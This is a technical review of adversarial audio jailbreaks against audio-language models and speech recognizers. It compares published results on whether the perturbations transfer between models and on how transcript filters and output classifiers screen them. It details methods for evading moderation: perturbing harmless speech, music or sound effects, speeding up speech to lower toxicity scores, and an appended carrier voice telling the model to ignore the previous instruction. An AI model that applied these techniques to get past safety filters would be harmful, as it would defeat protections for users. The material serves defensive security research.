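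With the other carriers in the table, the transcript showed almost no sign of an attack. Switching to them also did little to reduce the attack's success. On Qwen2-Audio, attacks carried by harmless speech succeeded less often than those using a spoken harmful request, but attacks carried by sound effects and music succeeded more often. A moderation tool that checks only the transcript therefore performs well against spoken harmful requests but badly against the other carriers, which an attacker is free to choose.

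Chen and colleagues also lowered the score by speeding up the speech. They included the speed change in the optimization, so the perturbation was made for the faster version. In one comparison, a further increase in speed cut the toxicity score from 0.35 to 0.02, and the attack still succeeded in every trial. They attribute the low scores to speech too fast for a recognizer to transcribe correctly. Garbled transcripts like these are dangerous for screening, but here both the speed and the perturbation were responsible for them.

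### A harmless transcript may still be wrong

A toxicity score near zero shows only that Whisper's text looked harmless. Whisper may have transcribed the carrier correctly, written nothing, produced nonsense or invented an innocent sentence. Chen and colleagues do not report a word error rate for the perturbed audio, so the toxicity scores cannot distinguish these cases. The paper gives one word error rate for Whisper-large-v3, an average of 49%, but that is for unperturbed audio of a synthetic voice reading strings of computer-generated text.

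The uncertainty is greater because the attacker who controlled the recording could alter it almost without limit. In the tests that produced one perturbation per recording, any result that remained valid audio was acceptable, so a perturbation could be loud enough to drown out its carrier. The listening test gives some evidence that the speech remained audible, since 73% of judgments on the harmless-speech recordings were that they contained a harmless instruction. But the listeners chose from a list instead of writing down the words, and the test used only three recordings of each type.

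WhisperInject, a method from Dingeto and colleagues, first searches for a harmful answer that the model itself will produce, then perturbs a harmless recording until the model gives that answer. Across five models, the average success rate was between 46.4% and 80.9%, depending on the set of requests and the judge. The researchers measured how well people could recognize the original recording, but despite the method's name, they did not run the audio through Whisper or any other transcriber.

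The listeners recognized the weather question every time. But the researchers asked them, "Does this audio sound like 'How's the weather today?'", which told them the sentence before they judged the audio. People understand distorted speech far more easily when they know what it is supposed to say, and a transcriber gets no such hint.

Dingeto and colleagues also calculated an intelligibility score that compares how the sound's energy rises and falls over time in the clean and perturbed recordings. An unchanged recording scores 1, while the perturbed recordings scored 0.70 under the tightest size limit and 0.59 under the loosest. They conclude that the speech remained largely intelligible, but the scores also show that the perturbations changed the signal considerably. Even the tightest limit was about 200 times the largest one that Gupta and colleagues describe as inaudible. The correct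 transcripts of the stealthy SALMONN recordings are therefore a poor guide to whether Whisper would write the perturbed weather question or something quite different.

Dingeto and colleagues conclude from their results that current text-based safety filters are insufficient. For a filter on the input, this claim holds if a transcriber writes the weather question correctly. But they did not transcribe the audio or test an input filter, and nobody has reported a transcript. Running the same files through Whisper would produce one.

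Their results are also less discouraging for output filters. One of the three judges used to decide whether an attack had succeeded was LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that Meta released for this kind of moderation. An attack counted as a success under LlamaGuard only if the classifier labeled the answer unsafe, so a service that ran the same classifier on its model's answers would have caught all of those successes.

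Gupta et al., Chen et al. and Dingeto et al. did not measure a standalone recognizer's word error rate on the perturbed recordings, so the printed transcripts and toxicity scores show the direction of the effect better than its size.

### If the language model receives only the transcript

If a service replaces the audio with a transcript before it reaches the language model, a correct transcript removes the perturbation. Suppose someone typed a harmful request and added the stealthy recording of the mountain question. The language model would receive the typed request and the words "What is the highest mountain in the world?" Gupta and colleagues had selected requests that SALMONN refused without a jailbreak, so adding a harmless question should make little difference.

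The hostile transcripts are a possible exception. If the language model received "I'm a bigot man!" as text, part of the attack would survive transcription. The persona explanation makes this plausible, since a persona can be set in text as well as in audio. One could test this by giving SALMONN's language model the transcript instead of the audio and comparing the success rates, but Gupta and colleagues do not report such a test. If the transcript had little effect, the hostile words would be a by-product of the attack rather than the reason it works.

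Chen and colleagues tested a system of this design, FunAudioLLM, which transcribes speech before its language model reads it. They used text jailbreaks read aloud by a synthetic voice, without perturbations. One type adds an optimized string of near-nonsense to a harmful request. It failed on FunAudioLLM, partly because the voice could not pronounce punctuation and partly because recognizers do not reproduce invented words. The 49% word error rate comes from this experiment, in which the researchers used Whisper-large-v3 to simulate the transcription step. Transcription easily breaks attacks that depend on an exact form, and a waveform perturbation depends on exact form even more than a string of text does.

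Jailbreaks written in ordinary language still worked on FunAudioLLM, because transcription preserves their meaning. Plain harmful requests succeeded more often when spoken than when typed. Chen and colleagues suggest that small errors from the synthetic voice and the recognizer interfere with the language model's refusals, though they did not test this explanation separately. If they are right, an untargeted perturbation that slightly garbles a harmful request could make it more likely to succeed under replacement, instead of just leaving the user without an answer.

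### If a filter reads the transcript and the model receives the audio

Screening works less well against the stealthy recordings of Gupta and colleagues, because the filter would read a correct transcript of a harmless question while SALMONN would still receive the perturbation. Filtering typed text as well could catch the harmful request, which was typed, but a voice-only service has no typed text to filter. The researchers also made one short sound, optimized on all five recordings together, that led to toxic output in 14 of 24 tests with harmless prompts, including one with no text prompt.

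In these cases, it hardly matters whether Whisper shares the attacked model's encoder, because even a closely related recognizer can transcribe the audio correctly, and a correct transcript shows no trace of the perturbation. A perturbation strong enough to change the transcript would leave a trace, but a filter for harmful content would flag it only if the new words happened to be hostile, as in "I'm a bigot man!" It would pass "I'm thinking about it".

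The transcripts that Chen and colleagues scored suggest that screening can work when the carrier is itself a harmful request. A score above 0.7 would trigger many filters, although each service sets its own threshold. Attackers could avoid this protection by switching to other carriers.

Checking the model's answers covers part of the gap. Chen and colleagues gave both the input and the response to Llama-Guard-3, the version of Meta's classifier that Dingeto and colleagues also used. When the attacker controlled the whole recording, the classifier flagged at least 94.3% of the harmful responses for every type of carrier, including music and sound effects. It also flagged between 50% and 100% of the harmless responses, though the sample contained few of these, and some repeated the harmful request without answering it. When the attacker added a sound after the user's question, the classifier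 flagged none of the successful attacks. The user had asked an ordinary question and received an insult, but the forced reply contained a single swear word and no dangerous information, so the classifier rated it safe.

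## Transfer between audio-language models, sorted by encoder

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a recording optimized to jailbreak one audio-language model works on another. Most of their open models use an encoder from the Whisper family. If shared encoder weights help a perturbation transfer, it should work better on targets that have the same Whisper encoder as its source. No target was a standalone speech recognizer, though some reportedly have an unaltered copy of Whisper's encoder.

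### The models and their encoders

The researchers optimized recordings on each of eight source models, then tested them on the other seven and on two models used only as targets, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. The carrier recordings came from a set of 50 spoken harmful requests. A classifier judged whether the target had carried out the request.

Some models' answers vary between trials, so the researchers tried each recording ten times. They report the share of all trials that succeeded (the per-trial rate) and the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten trials (the any-of-ten rate).

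Chen and colleagues mention Whisper as an example of the encoders in their source models, but do not say which version each model uses. In the table, "reportedly" marks details taken from common descriptions of the models. These details, and the comparisons that depend on them, are less certain than the rest.

| Model | Source of the encoder | Trained further? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | Whisper large-v2 | Yes |
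| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large-v3 | Probably |
| SALMONN | Whisper, reportedly large-v2, plus BEATs | Reportedly not |
| LLaSM | Reportedly Whisper large-v2 | Reportedly not |
| LLaMA-Omni | Reportedly Whisper large-v3 | Reportedly not |
| Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2 | Reportedly Whisper small | Unclear |
| BLSP | Reportedly Whisper small | Reportedly not |
| ICHIGO (target only) | Discrete tokens, reportedly from a tokenizer built on Whisper | Unclear |
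| SpeechGPT (target only) | Discrete tokens from HuBERT, a speech encoder unrelated to Whisper | Not applicable |

If the entry for LLaMA-Omni is right, the model has the same encoder as standalone Whisper-large-v3. Attacking Qwen2-Audio and testing on LLaMA-Omni is then the closest this experiment comes to testing transfer from Qwen2-Audio to Whisper.

### The target matters more than the source

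Averaged over all sources, the per-trial rate was 0.5% on Qwen2-Audio and 37.4% on BLSP. Differences this large mostly reflect how readily each target refuses. A better test for an encoder effect is to hold the target fixed and compare sources that share its Whisper version with sources that do not. The averages below come from Chen and colleagues' per-trial rates.

| Target | Requests tested (inferred) | Sources with the same Whisper version | Other sources |
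|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 3 | 28.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-Audio | 8 | 20.0% | 9.3% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 23 | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| Mini-Omni | 40 | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| LLaSM | 39 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 50 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 28 | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| BLSP | 13 | 27.0% | 41.6% |

Sources with the same Whisper version as the target did better on four targets and worse on the other four. Their average advantage, with each target weighted equally, was about one percentage point. Data this noisy could easily obscure a small effect, but a large and consistent one should have shown up.

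The two biggest advantages are also on the targets with the fewest requests. Chen and colleagues left out requests that a model already answered without an attack and do not list how many remained, so the counts in the table are inferred from the rates. For example, every any-of-ten rate on SALMONN is 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, which suggests three requests. SALMONN would then have answered 47 of the 50 requests without a perturbation, and its results would describe only the three it refused. Two of the published rates for recordings made on Qwen-Audio do not fit the inferred counts, so the published table may contain small errors.

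The any-of-ten rate makes transfer look stronger on models that vary their answers, so differences between target models partly reflect how much their answers vary. Recordings made on Qwen-Audio had an any-of-ten rate of 100% on SALMONN, but succeeded in only 36.7% of individual trials, which would be 11 of 30. On LLaMA-Omni, BLSP and ICHIGO, the two rates are always equal, presumably because those models give the same answer every time.

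### Pairs with the same Whisper encoder

Results for Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2, which come from the same developers, seem at first to support the shared-weights argument. Recordings made on Mini-Omni succeeded in 22.6% of trials on Mini-Omni2, and those made on Mini-Omni2 succeeded in 20.3% on Mini-Omni. No other source model had as high a transfer rate to either target. Direct attacks succeeded in 48.7% of trials on Mini-Omni2 and 40.3% on Mini-Omni, so the transferred recordings were about half as effective.

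The BLSP results make that explanation less convincing. BLSP reportedly uses the same size of Whisper, yet its recordings had the lowest success rate of any source on Mini-Omni2, at 2.2%, and the second lowest on Mini-Omni, at 11.3%. If all three encoders descend from the same weights, the two Mini-Omni models' high rates probably come from something else they share, such as their language model or training data.

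The results for Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni don't support a link between encoder and transfer either. Recordings made on Qwen2-Audio succeeded in 14.3% of trials on LLaMA-Omni, while those made on Mini-Omni2 succeeded in 25.0%, even though Mini-Omni2's encoder should share no weights with LLaMA-Omni's. But 14.3% is apparently only 4 of 28 requests, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 32%, which includes the average for the other sources.

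In the other direction, recordings made on LLaMA-Omni never succeeded on Qwen2-Audio. This is weak evidence about the pair, since no source model's recordings had a success rate above 1.8% on Qwen2-Audio. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio resists because Alibaba trained it on private data. The resistance could also come from an encoder whose weights have moved away from Whisper's, or from a language model that refuses more firmly.

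Attacks computed from Qwen2-Audio's own gradients succeeded in 83.6% of trials, so the model is not robust in general. For LLaSM, the success rate was 85.8% for attacks computed from its own gradients and at most 3.3% for transferred attacks. Attacks on both models rarely succeeded without the target's own gradients.

The strongest evidence that shared encoder weights help attacks transfer comes from SALMONN and Qwen-Audio, which have different language models. Recordings made against SALMONN succeeded 22.5% of the time on Qwen-Audio, and those made against Qwen-Audio succeeded 36.7% of the time on SALMONN. Each was the highest rate for its target, but these two targets had only eight and three requests. LLaSM, which reportedly uses the same Whisper version, shows no clear pattern. Recordings made against SALMONN had the highest success rate on it, at 3.3%, and those made against Qwen-Audio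 had the lowest, at 0.3%.

### Two models that turn sound into tokens

SpeechGPT and ICHIGO divide a recording into short segments and replace each with a token from a fixed vocabulary. Chen and colleagues note that this loses information. A perturbation can affect the language model only if it changes at least one token, and a small perturbation may not change any.

Transfer succeeded in 14.8% to 37.0% of trials on ICHIGO, compared with 1.4% to 5.0% on SpeechGPT. This gap fits the shared-weights argument if ICHIGO's tokenizer comes from Whisper, because SpeechGPT's comes from HuBERT. But Qwen2-Audio and LLaSM both have Whisper encoders and were at least as hard to jailbreak as SpeechGPT. ICHIGO also seems more compliant. Judging by the rates, it answered 23 of the 50 requests without an attack, while SpeechGPT answered six.

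Of the source models, LLaMA-Omni produced the perturbations that succeeded most often on ICHIGO. Both models use language models from Meta's Llama family, so a shared language model could explain the result as well as a shared encoder could. However, LLaMA-Omni led Qwen-Audio by only one request.

### Would random noise have worked as well?

Any disturbance to a recording might occasionally stop a model from refusing, and a model whose answers vary might comply with a request it refused earlier, even when the recording is clean. To show that the optimization itself transferred, an experiment has to compare transferred perturbations with random noise or repeated trials of the clean recording. Chen and colleagues report neither comparison for their transfer tests.

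An earlier experiment, *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), did include noise. It used four audio-language models built at Amazon, all with the same frozen encoder, which Amazon had trained itself and which is unrelated to Whisper. Two had the language model Flan-T5 and two had Mistral. One of the Flan-T5 models skipped an initial round of training on transcription, and one of the Mistral models had extra safety training on text.

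The researchers recorded 15 people reading 180 harmful questions and optimized a perturbation for each recording. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge model rated the answer both unsafe and relevant to the question. The perturbations averaged 62 to 68 decibels below the speech and succeeded 93% to 97% of the time on the models they were made for. The researchers then tested the perturbed recordings on the other models, and on SpeechGPT as an unrelated target.

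The noise test added white noise at 30 or 60 decibels below the speech, tried each recording three times, and counted the recording as a success if any try succeeded. The paper doesn't describe repeated tries for transferred perturbations, so noise probably had an advantage. The ranges below cover the different sources and the two noise levels.

| Target | Transferred perturbations | Random noise, any of three tries |
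|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.2–19.5% | 2.7–3.4% |
| Mistral, extra safety training | 6.6–11.9% | 5.0–7.3% |
| Flan-T5, trained on transcription | 1.7–6.0% | 1.7–2.8% |
| Flan-T5, not trained on transcription | 0.0–3.7% | 0.3–0.6% |
| SpeechGPT | 6.3–10.4% | 20.3–22.2% |

On the standard Mistral model, transferred perturbations worked clearly better than noise, even with fewer tries. A perturbation made on a Flan-T5 model worked almost as well (17.8%) as one made on the other Mistral model (19.5%). Sharing a language model therefore added little, which suggests that the transfer depended on the encoder or something else the four models had in common. Peri and colleagues trained all four in similar ways on similar data, so the experiment cannot isolate the encoder's effect.

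On SpeechGPT, noise succeeded roughly 2 to 3.5 times as often as the transferred perturbations, partly because it had extra tries. If its three tries were independent, a 22.2% chance of at least one success would mean about 8% per try. That is within the range for transferred perturbations, so the optimization seems to have contributed nothing on SpeechGPT.

This is the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that related models share weaknesses that unrelated ones do not. It is also the oldest, and the perturbations were unusually easy to disrupt. The researchers stopped optimizing as soon as an attack succeeded. Adding white noise 60 decibels below the speech to the attacked recordings cut the success rate on the source models from over 90% to at most 8.1%. Chen and colleagues ran their attacks for a fixed 500 rounds with no size limit, which may have produced more robust perturbations.

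Chen and colleagues' transferred recordings succeeded in 10.0% to 36.7% of trials on SALMONN. The closest thing to a noise baseline for their targets is the 8% that Gupta and colleagues measured on the same model. The figures are not directly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues typed their harmful requests. Still, 10.0% would be 3 of 30 trials, too few to distinguish from an 8% baseline.

### A forced reply from GPT-4o-Audio

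Recordings with harmful requests never succeeded on GPT-4o-Audio, whichever model the perturbations were made against. Chen and colleagues think OpenAI's safety training and filters are the likely reason. The perturbations were added to speech that stated the harmful request, so a transcript filter like the one described in OpenAI's system card could have blocked the recordings. The 0% success rate therefore does not show whether the perturbations affected the model.

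The researchers had more success forcing the rude reply. In this attack, the attacker adds a sound after someone else's harmless question. The carrier was a voice telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and give the rude reply. An attack succeeded if the model's answer began with that reply. The success rate was 13% to 34%, depending on the source model.

These rates count a success if any of ten trials worked, so the per-trial rate could be as low as a tenth of those figures. The carrier also states the desired reply aloud, and the model could have just obeyed it. Chen and colleagues excluded cases that succeeded without a perturbation. In one example from the paper, a user asks how many stars are in the solar system, and the unperturbed voice tells the model to give a rude reply. GPT-4o-Audio answers the question correctly, but gives the rude reply when the perturbation is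 added. The exclusion and the example suggest that the perturbation helped, although a model that varies its answers might sometimes obey the unperturbed voice too.

This is targeted transfer, but it would be unremarkable for a speech recognizer to transcribe the same sentence, because the sentence is spoken in the carrier audio. The result also can't be sorted by encoder lineage, because GPT-4o-Audio is a closed model and its relation to Whisper is unknown.

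### Tests on other models

Some papers use "transfer" to mean that an attack also works on new data or instructions, rather than on another model. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, an IBM model with a different type of encoder, by optimizing a short sound to play before any recording. A 3.2-second version silenced Qwen2-Audio on 99.9% of recordings from the main test collection, and usually also worked on other collections, languages and instructions. The researchers call this transferability, but they report no test in which a sound made for one model was played to the other or to a separate recognizer. They leave attacks on models whose weights are unavailable to future work.

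In one experiment, Ma and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, and optimized a sound that made it transcribe the English instead. The transcripts had a word error rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when the researchers asked for a transcript without adding the sound. The sound therefore overrode the instruction while leaving almost all of the words intact. Such an attack need not garble the transcript of a separate recognizer with a similar encoder, though the researchers did not test one.

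*GRM* (2026) describes perturbations restricted to selected frequency bands and tests them across four audio-language models. Jailbreak success fell in most cases, and word error rate often rose, when a perturbation made on one model was used on another. Perturbations made on Qwen2.5-Omni were a partial exception, succeeding 71.2% of the time on LLaMA-Omni2 and 70.2% on MERaLiON, but with word error rates of 43.0% and 29.0%.

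The paper suggests that these perturbations' broader coverage may partly explain why they transfer better and do more damage. If so, they may transfer because they disrupt speech processing in general, rather than because they exploit a weakness that particular models share. That would make them more likely to garble a separate speech recognizer's output too, whatever its encoder.

### What a jailbreak on another model implies for a transcript

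When a perturbed recording of a spoken harmful request works on a second audio-language model, that model has carried out the request, so it must have recovered the request from the audio despite the perturbation. If a transcriber has the same encoder as that model, its decoder receives the same vectors. The transcript will then most likely be the harmful request, perhaps with a few errors, and a filter could check it.

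Failed transfers are harder to interpret. The target may have recognized the request and refused it, in which case a related transcriber should also transcribe it correctly. Or the perturbation may have garbled the request, so the target answered a different question. Chen and colleagues' success rates do not distinguish these cases. Having each target transcribe the recording as well as respond to it would separate them.

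The transfer tests on harmful requests also leave out the recordings that matter most for screening, which are those made from harmless audio. Chen and colleagues made jailbreaks from harmless speech, music and sound effects, but did not try them on other models. If a second model gave the same harmful answer to a perturbed question about the weather, the harmful content would have to come from the perturbation, because the spoken words contain none.

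## Transfer between speech recognizers

Researchers have tested transfer between speech recognizers under tighter control than between audio-language models, because they can train several copies of one recognizer that differ in a single respect and compare the transcripts. In the oldest of these experiments, targeted perturbations transferred only when the attacker's chosen sentence was very close to the correct one. But the researchers had trained those recognizers from scratch. Many developers now start from a public model such as Whisper, and perturbations transfer much more easily between recognizers built from the same model.

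### Copies that differ only by chance

In *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) surveyed attacks on voice systems and added an experiment. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open recognizer with a recurrent network, which processes sound step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. The copies had the same design, settings and training recordings, and differed only in the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate a network's starting weights.

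The researchers took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and perturbed them so that one copy would write a chosen sentence, such as "open the door" or "delete my messages". None of the 17,243 resulting recordings made any other copy write the chosen sentence or even rank it among its ten most likely transcripts. A second attack method, chosen because it makes the attacked copy more confident in the false transcript, produced 239,968 recordings, and none of those transferred either. These totals overstate the evidence because they include many versions of the same 98 recordings.

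Perturbations made against one speech recognizer also failed to transfer to copies trained from the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so two supposedly identical training runs end with different weights.

Perturbations did transfer when the target sentence was very close to the correct one, as "Mary belittled a lamb" is to "Mary had a little lamb". When the target was the model's second most likely transcript, 6.5% of the quieter perturbations and 40% of the louder ones transferred. For the third most likely, the rates were 3.0% and 31%.

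The experiment counted a transfer as successful only if the transcript matched the chosen sentence. Gibberish counted as a failure, so the zeros do not show that the other copies transcribed the recordings correctly.

The survey also mentions a possible exception. In earlier work, perturbations made for the recognizer Kaldi also fooled a commercial system from iFlytek. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same pretrained Kaldi model, and suggested that perturbations might transfer between a model and its fine-tuned copy. This was a guess in 2020, but later experiments tested it directly.

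### Why the chosen sentence gets lost

*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, investigates what blocks transfer. The researchers first removed or changed parts of DeepSpeech one at a time, but the transfer rate stayed at 0%. They concluded that the model was too complex for any single change to matter, and switched to a toy recognizer with about 250,000 weights that recognized the spoken digits one to nine.

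They trained five identical copies of a speech recognizer and made 4,050 perturbed recordings, each aimed at a particular wrong digit. They then changed one feature of the recognizer or its data at a time, retrained all five copies, and repeated the attack.

| Change to the toy recognizer | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the fixed sound-processing step | 60% |
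| A non-recurrent layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording, instead of a sequence of letters | 99% |
| Images of handwritten digits replace the sound | 19% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in each recording instead of one | 4% |

The four-digit result is roughly what simple probability predicts. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer in $0.42^4$, or about 3%, of recordings. The same reasoning shows why targeted and untargeted transfer differ so much on ordinary sentences. For a sentence of $n$ words,

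$$P(\text{every chosen word appears}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

where $p$ is the chance that the target model writes the attacker's word at a given position and $q$ the chance that it writes any wrong word there. With 15 words, even a 90% chance per word gives the complete chosen sentence only 21% of the time, while a 10% chance of an error at each word spoils 79% of transcripts. Real recognizers use context, so their errors are not independent, but the calculation gives a sense of the gap.

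Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognizers to remain resistant to targeted transfer, because accurate recognition requires large vocabularies and long outputs. Whisper has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and produces long outputs. But it has no recurrent layers, and removing recurrent layers from the toy model more than doubled transfer. Because the toy model was tested on only nine digits and Whisper is thousands of times larger, this result doesn't show how these factors combine in Whisper.

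### A dispute over the cause

In a rival survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject the idea that something inherent in speech recognition prevents transfer. They report that perturbations computed on DeepSpeech also worked on commercial systems whose design and training data they did not know, including Microsoft's Bing speech service. They released recordings and demonstrations as evidence.

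Some researchers think earlier perturbations failed to transfer because they contained only weak features of the target phrase. A perturbation can make one model output "open the door" by exploiting that model's quirks, without adding much that another system would recognize as those words. A perturbation with stronger features of the phrase is more likely to work on another recognizer.

The near-miss experiment fits this explanation, since louder perturbations transferred much more often. The second DeepSpeech attack fits it less well. The source model transcribed the resulting recordings as the chosen sentence with over 90% confidence, but they failed on every other copy. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because high confidence in one model may just mean that the perturbation exploits that model's quirks more fully.

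The two surveys conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One shows that standard perturbations made against one copy of DeepSpeech almost never make a separately trained copy output a target sentence very different from the original. The other shows that an attacker can sometimes make a different system transcribe a chosen phrase. Newer methods optimize for transfer. For an ordinary jailbreak of an audio-language model, the older result about standard perturbations is more relevant, because the attacker has no reason to make a speech recognizer output any particular text.

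### One encoder with two readers

Before they attacked Whisper, Olivier and Raj compared recognizers whose design and training overlapped to different degrees (*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, 2022). Two of the recognizers had exactly the same recurrent encoder, but one produced the text directly from the encoder's output, while the other passed that output to a decoder that wrote the text token by token. Olivier and Raj made the same comparison with a Transformer, the non-recurrent type of network used in Whisper.

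They also tested wav2vec2, a speech model whose encoder first learns from recordings without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining). The model is then fine-tuned to transcribe speech. Two of the wav2vec2 recognizers started from the same pretrained encoder, but one was fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech and the other on 100 hours. A third, larger wav2vec2 model had a different architecture and different starting weights.

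The table shows word error rates on the target model. Untargeted attacks are scored against the correct transcript, so a high rate means the perturbation transferred. Targeted attacks are scored against the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means the attack transferred, and 0% would be a perfect match.

| Source → target | What they share | Target's error rate on clean speech | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
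|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, direct reading → recurrent, with decoder | The encoder | 5% | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer, direct reading → recurrent, with decoder | Training data | 5% | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent, direct reading → Transformer, with decoder | Training data | 4% | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec2, 960 hours → 100 hours | Pretrained encoder | 6% | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec2, 100 hours → 960 hours | Pretrained encoder | 4% | 84% | 61% |
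| wav2vec2, 960 hours → large | Type of pretraining | 3% | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec2, large → 960 hours | Type of pretraining | 4% | 37% | 63% |

The first row is close to the case where an audio-language model has an exact copy of Whisper's encoder. Its result matches the prediction based on shared weights. The perturbation ruined the transcript, but the attacker had almost no control over what replaced it. A weak attack doesn't explain this lack of control, since 91% of the targeted perturbations worked on the source model. But the two recognizers had more in common than Whisper and an audio-language model do, because their shared encoder was trained for both at once and both were trained to transcribe.

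With wav2vec2, the attacker kept some control over the other model's transcript. The transcript had a word error rate of 48% against the attacker's sentence, so it contained many of the attacker's words. Olivier and Raj believed this was the first targeted attack to transfer between speech recognizers. The perturbations also transferred partly from the large model to a smaller one with different starting weights, so a shared encoder can't fully explain the transfer. The targeted tests used only 100 recordings.

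In another experiment, they attacked a pretrained wav2vec2 encoder before anyone had fine-tuned it to transcribe. They chose the perturbation to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value, which required neither a decoder nor a transcript. At 20 decibels below the speech, the perturbation raised the error rates of the two recognizers fine-tuned from that encoder to 82% and 96%. The error rate reached only 10% for the large wav2vec2 model and between 8% and 23% for the four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining. In this experiment, the recognizers fine-tuned from the attacked encoder were clearly more vulnerable than the others.

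*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* tests leading self-supervised recognizers and concludes that they are unusually vulnerable to targeted attacks that transfer between them. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) also claims, in its subtitle, targeted and transferable attacks on self-supervised recognizers. The broad claim that targeted perturbations almost never transfer between recognizers was therefore out of date within about two years.

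It is less clear whether this extends to Whisper, which OpenAI trained on recordings with transcripts, not by self-supervision. Olivier and Raj suspected that targeted transfer depends on self-supervised pretraining. If so, two systems with encoders derived from Whisper may not show it. They should show it if transfer depends mainly on the encoders being derived from the same model.

### Fine-tuned copies of Whisper

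The best evidence on models derived from Whisper comes from *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned four public recognizers on about 30 hours of speech each in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Two were Whisper models, and the others were wav2vec2 and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages. The researchers computed untargeted perturbations on each public model, kept them at least 27 decibels below the speech, and tested the perturbed audio unchanged on the fine-tuned copy.

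The table gives word error rates averaged over the three languages. Rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| Model | Fine-tuned copy, clean speech | Public model, perturbed speech | Fine-tuned copy, perturbed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6% | 143.4% | 93.4% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 15.7% | 148.3% | 83.4% |
| wav2vec2 | 18.3% | 114.7% | 100.4% |
| MMS | 15.9% | 137.4% | 93.1% |

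Perturbations computed on the public model made the fine-tuned copies almost useless. Random noise of the same strength would be very unlikely to do this. In Olivier and Raj's tests on English, white noise as strong as the speech raised Whisper medium's error rate only to 36.5%, and these perturbations had less than a tenth of the speech's amplitude.

Fine-tuning weakened the effect, especially on Whisper. The share of wrong characters, which is less distorted by extra words, fell from 85% on the public medium model to 49% on its fine-tuned copy, and from 83% to 43% for large-v3-turbo. For wav2vec2, it fell only from 62% to 53%. That difference is consistent with self-supervised pretraining making transfer easier, although the models differ in many other ways.

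In a separate test, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium and wav2vec2 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech and measured transfer at several points. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the error rate on perturbed speech fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. This weakens the earlier prediction that transfer should decline as training continues, at least for errors. But the training that turned Whisper's encoder into part of Kimi-Audio covered far more audio and also taught the model tasks other than transcription.

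The experiment also leaves open whether targeted attacks transfer. Nafez and colleagues did not test them, so there is no Whisper result to compare with the partial transfer of targeted attacks between wav2vec2 models.

The type of error matters for any filter that reads the transcript. Nafez and colleagues found that wav2vec2 and MMS tended to break words into malformed pieces, which a filter could treat as a warning. Whisper more often repeated itself or wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching, which contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to catch. The entry for garbled words in the earlier table of outcomes is therefore too optimistic for Whisper, whose wrong transcripts may not look garbled.

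Developers can reduce this kind of transfer with the researchers' method, TransferBreaker. It adds perturbations made on the public model to the fine-tuning data and trains the copy to keep its internal response stable. Across all models and languages, it cut the error rate on transferred perturbations from 92.6% to 27.8%, while the rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. In tests on three of the models, an attacker who knew the method and trained a similar copy still raised error rates to between 37% and 49%. Olivier and Raj tested a cruder defense, adding random noise before transcription. It reduced the error rate of an attacked Whisper base model from 90.3% to 35.6% but almost tripled its errors on clean speech, from 3.4% to 9.6%.

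Either defense would help a filter mainly when the carrier is a spoken harmful request, because even a perfect transcript of a harmless carrier contains nothing for the filter to block.

### From one Whisper size to another

A service may test attacks on one Whisper model and deploy another, or it may pair an audio-language model that uses the Whisper large-v3 encoder with a Whisper small transcriber. Existing attacks on Whisper provide little evidence of whether perturbations transfer between such models. Olivier and Raj attacked every size from tiny to large, but they always used the target model's own gradients and report no test of whether a perturbation made for one size affects another. The 2024 attack that silences Whisper with a short sound also used a separate sound for each model.

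The results for individual model sizes still provide some evidence. Olivier and Raj measured the following word error rates for the multilingual models under untargeted perturbations 40 decibels below the speech.

| Whisper model | Clean speech | Perturbed speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 96.1% |
| Base | 3.4% | 80.4% |
| Small | 2.0% | 61.5% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 38.9% |
| Large | 1.6% | 34.1% |

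Larger models made fewer errors even when the attacker used those models' own gradients. A perturbation just strong enough to disrupt a small model would probably do less damage to a large one, even if it exploited a shared weakness. When a perturbation made against a large model is used on a small one, the small model's greater fragility might make up for some of the effect lost in transfer.

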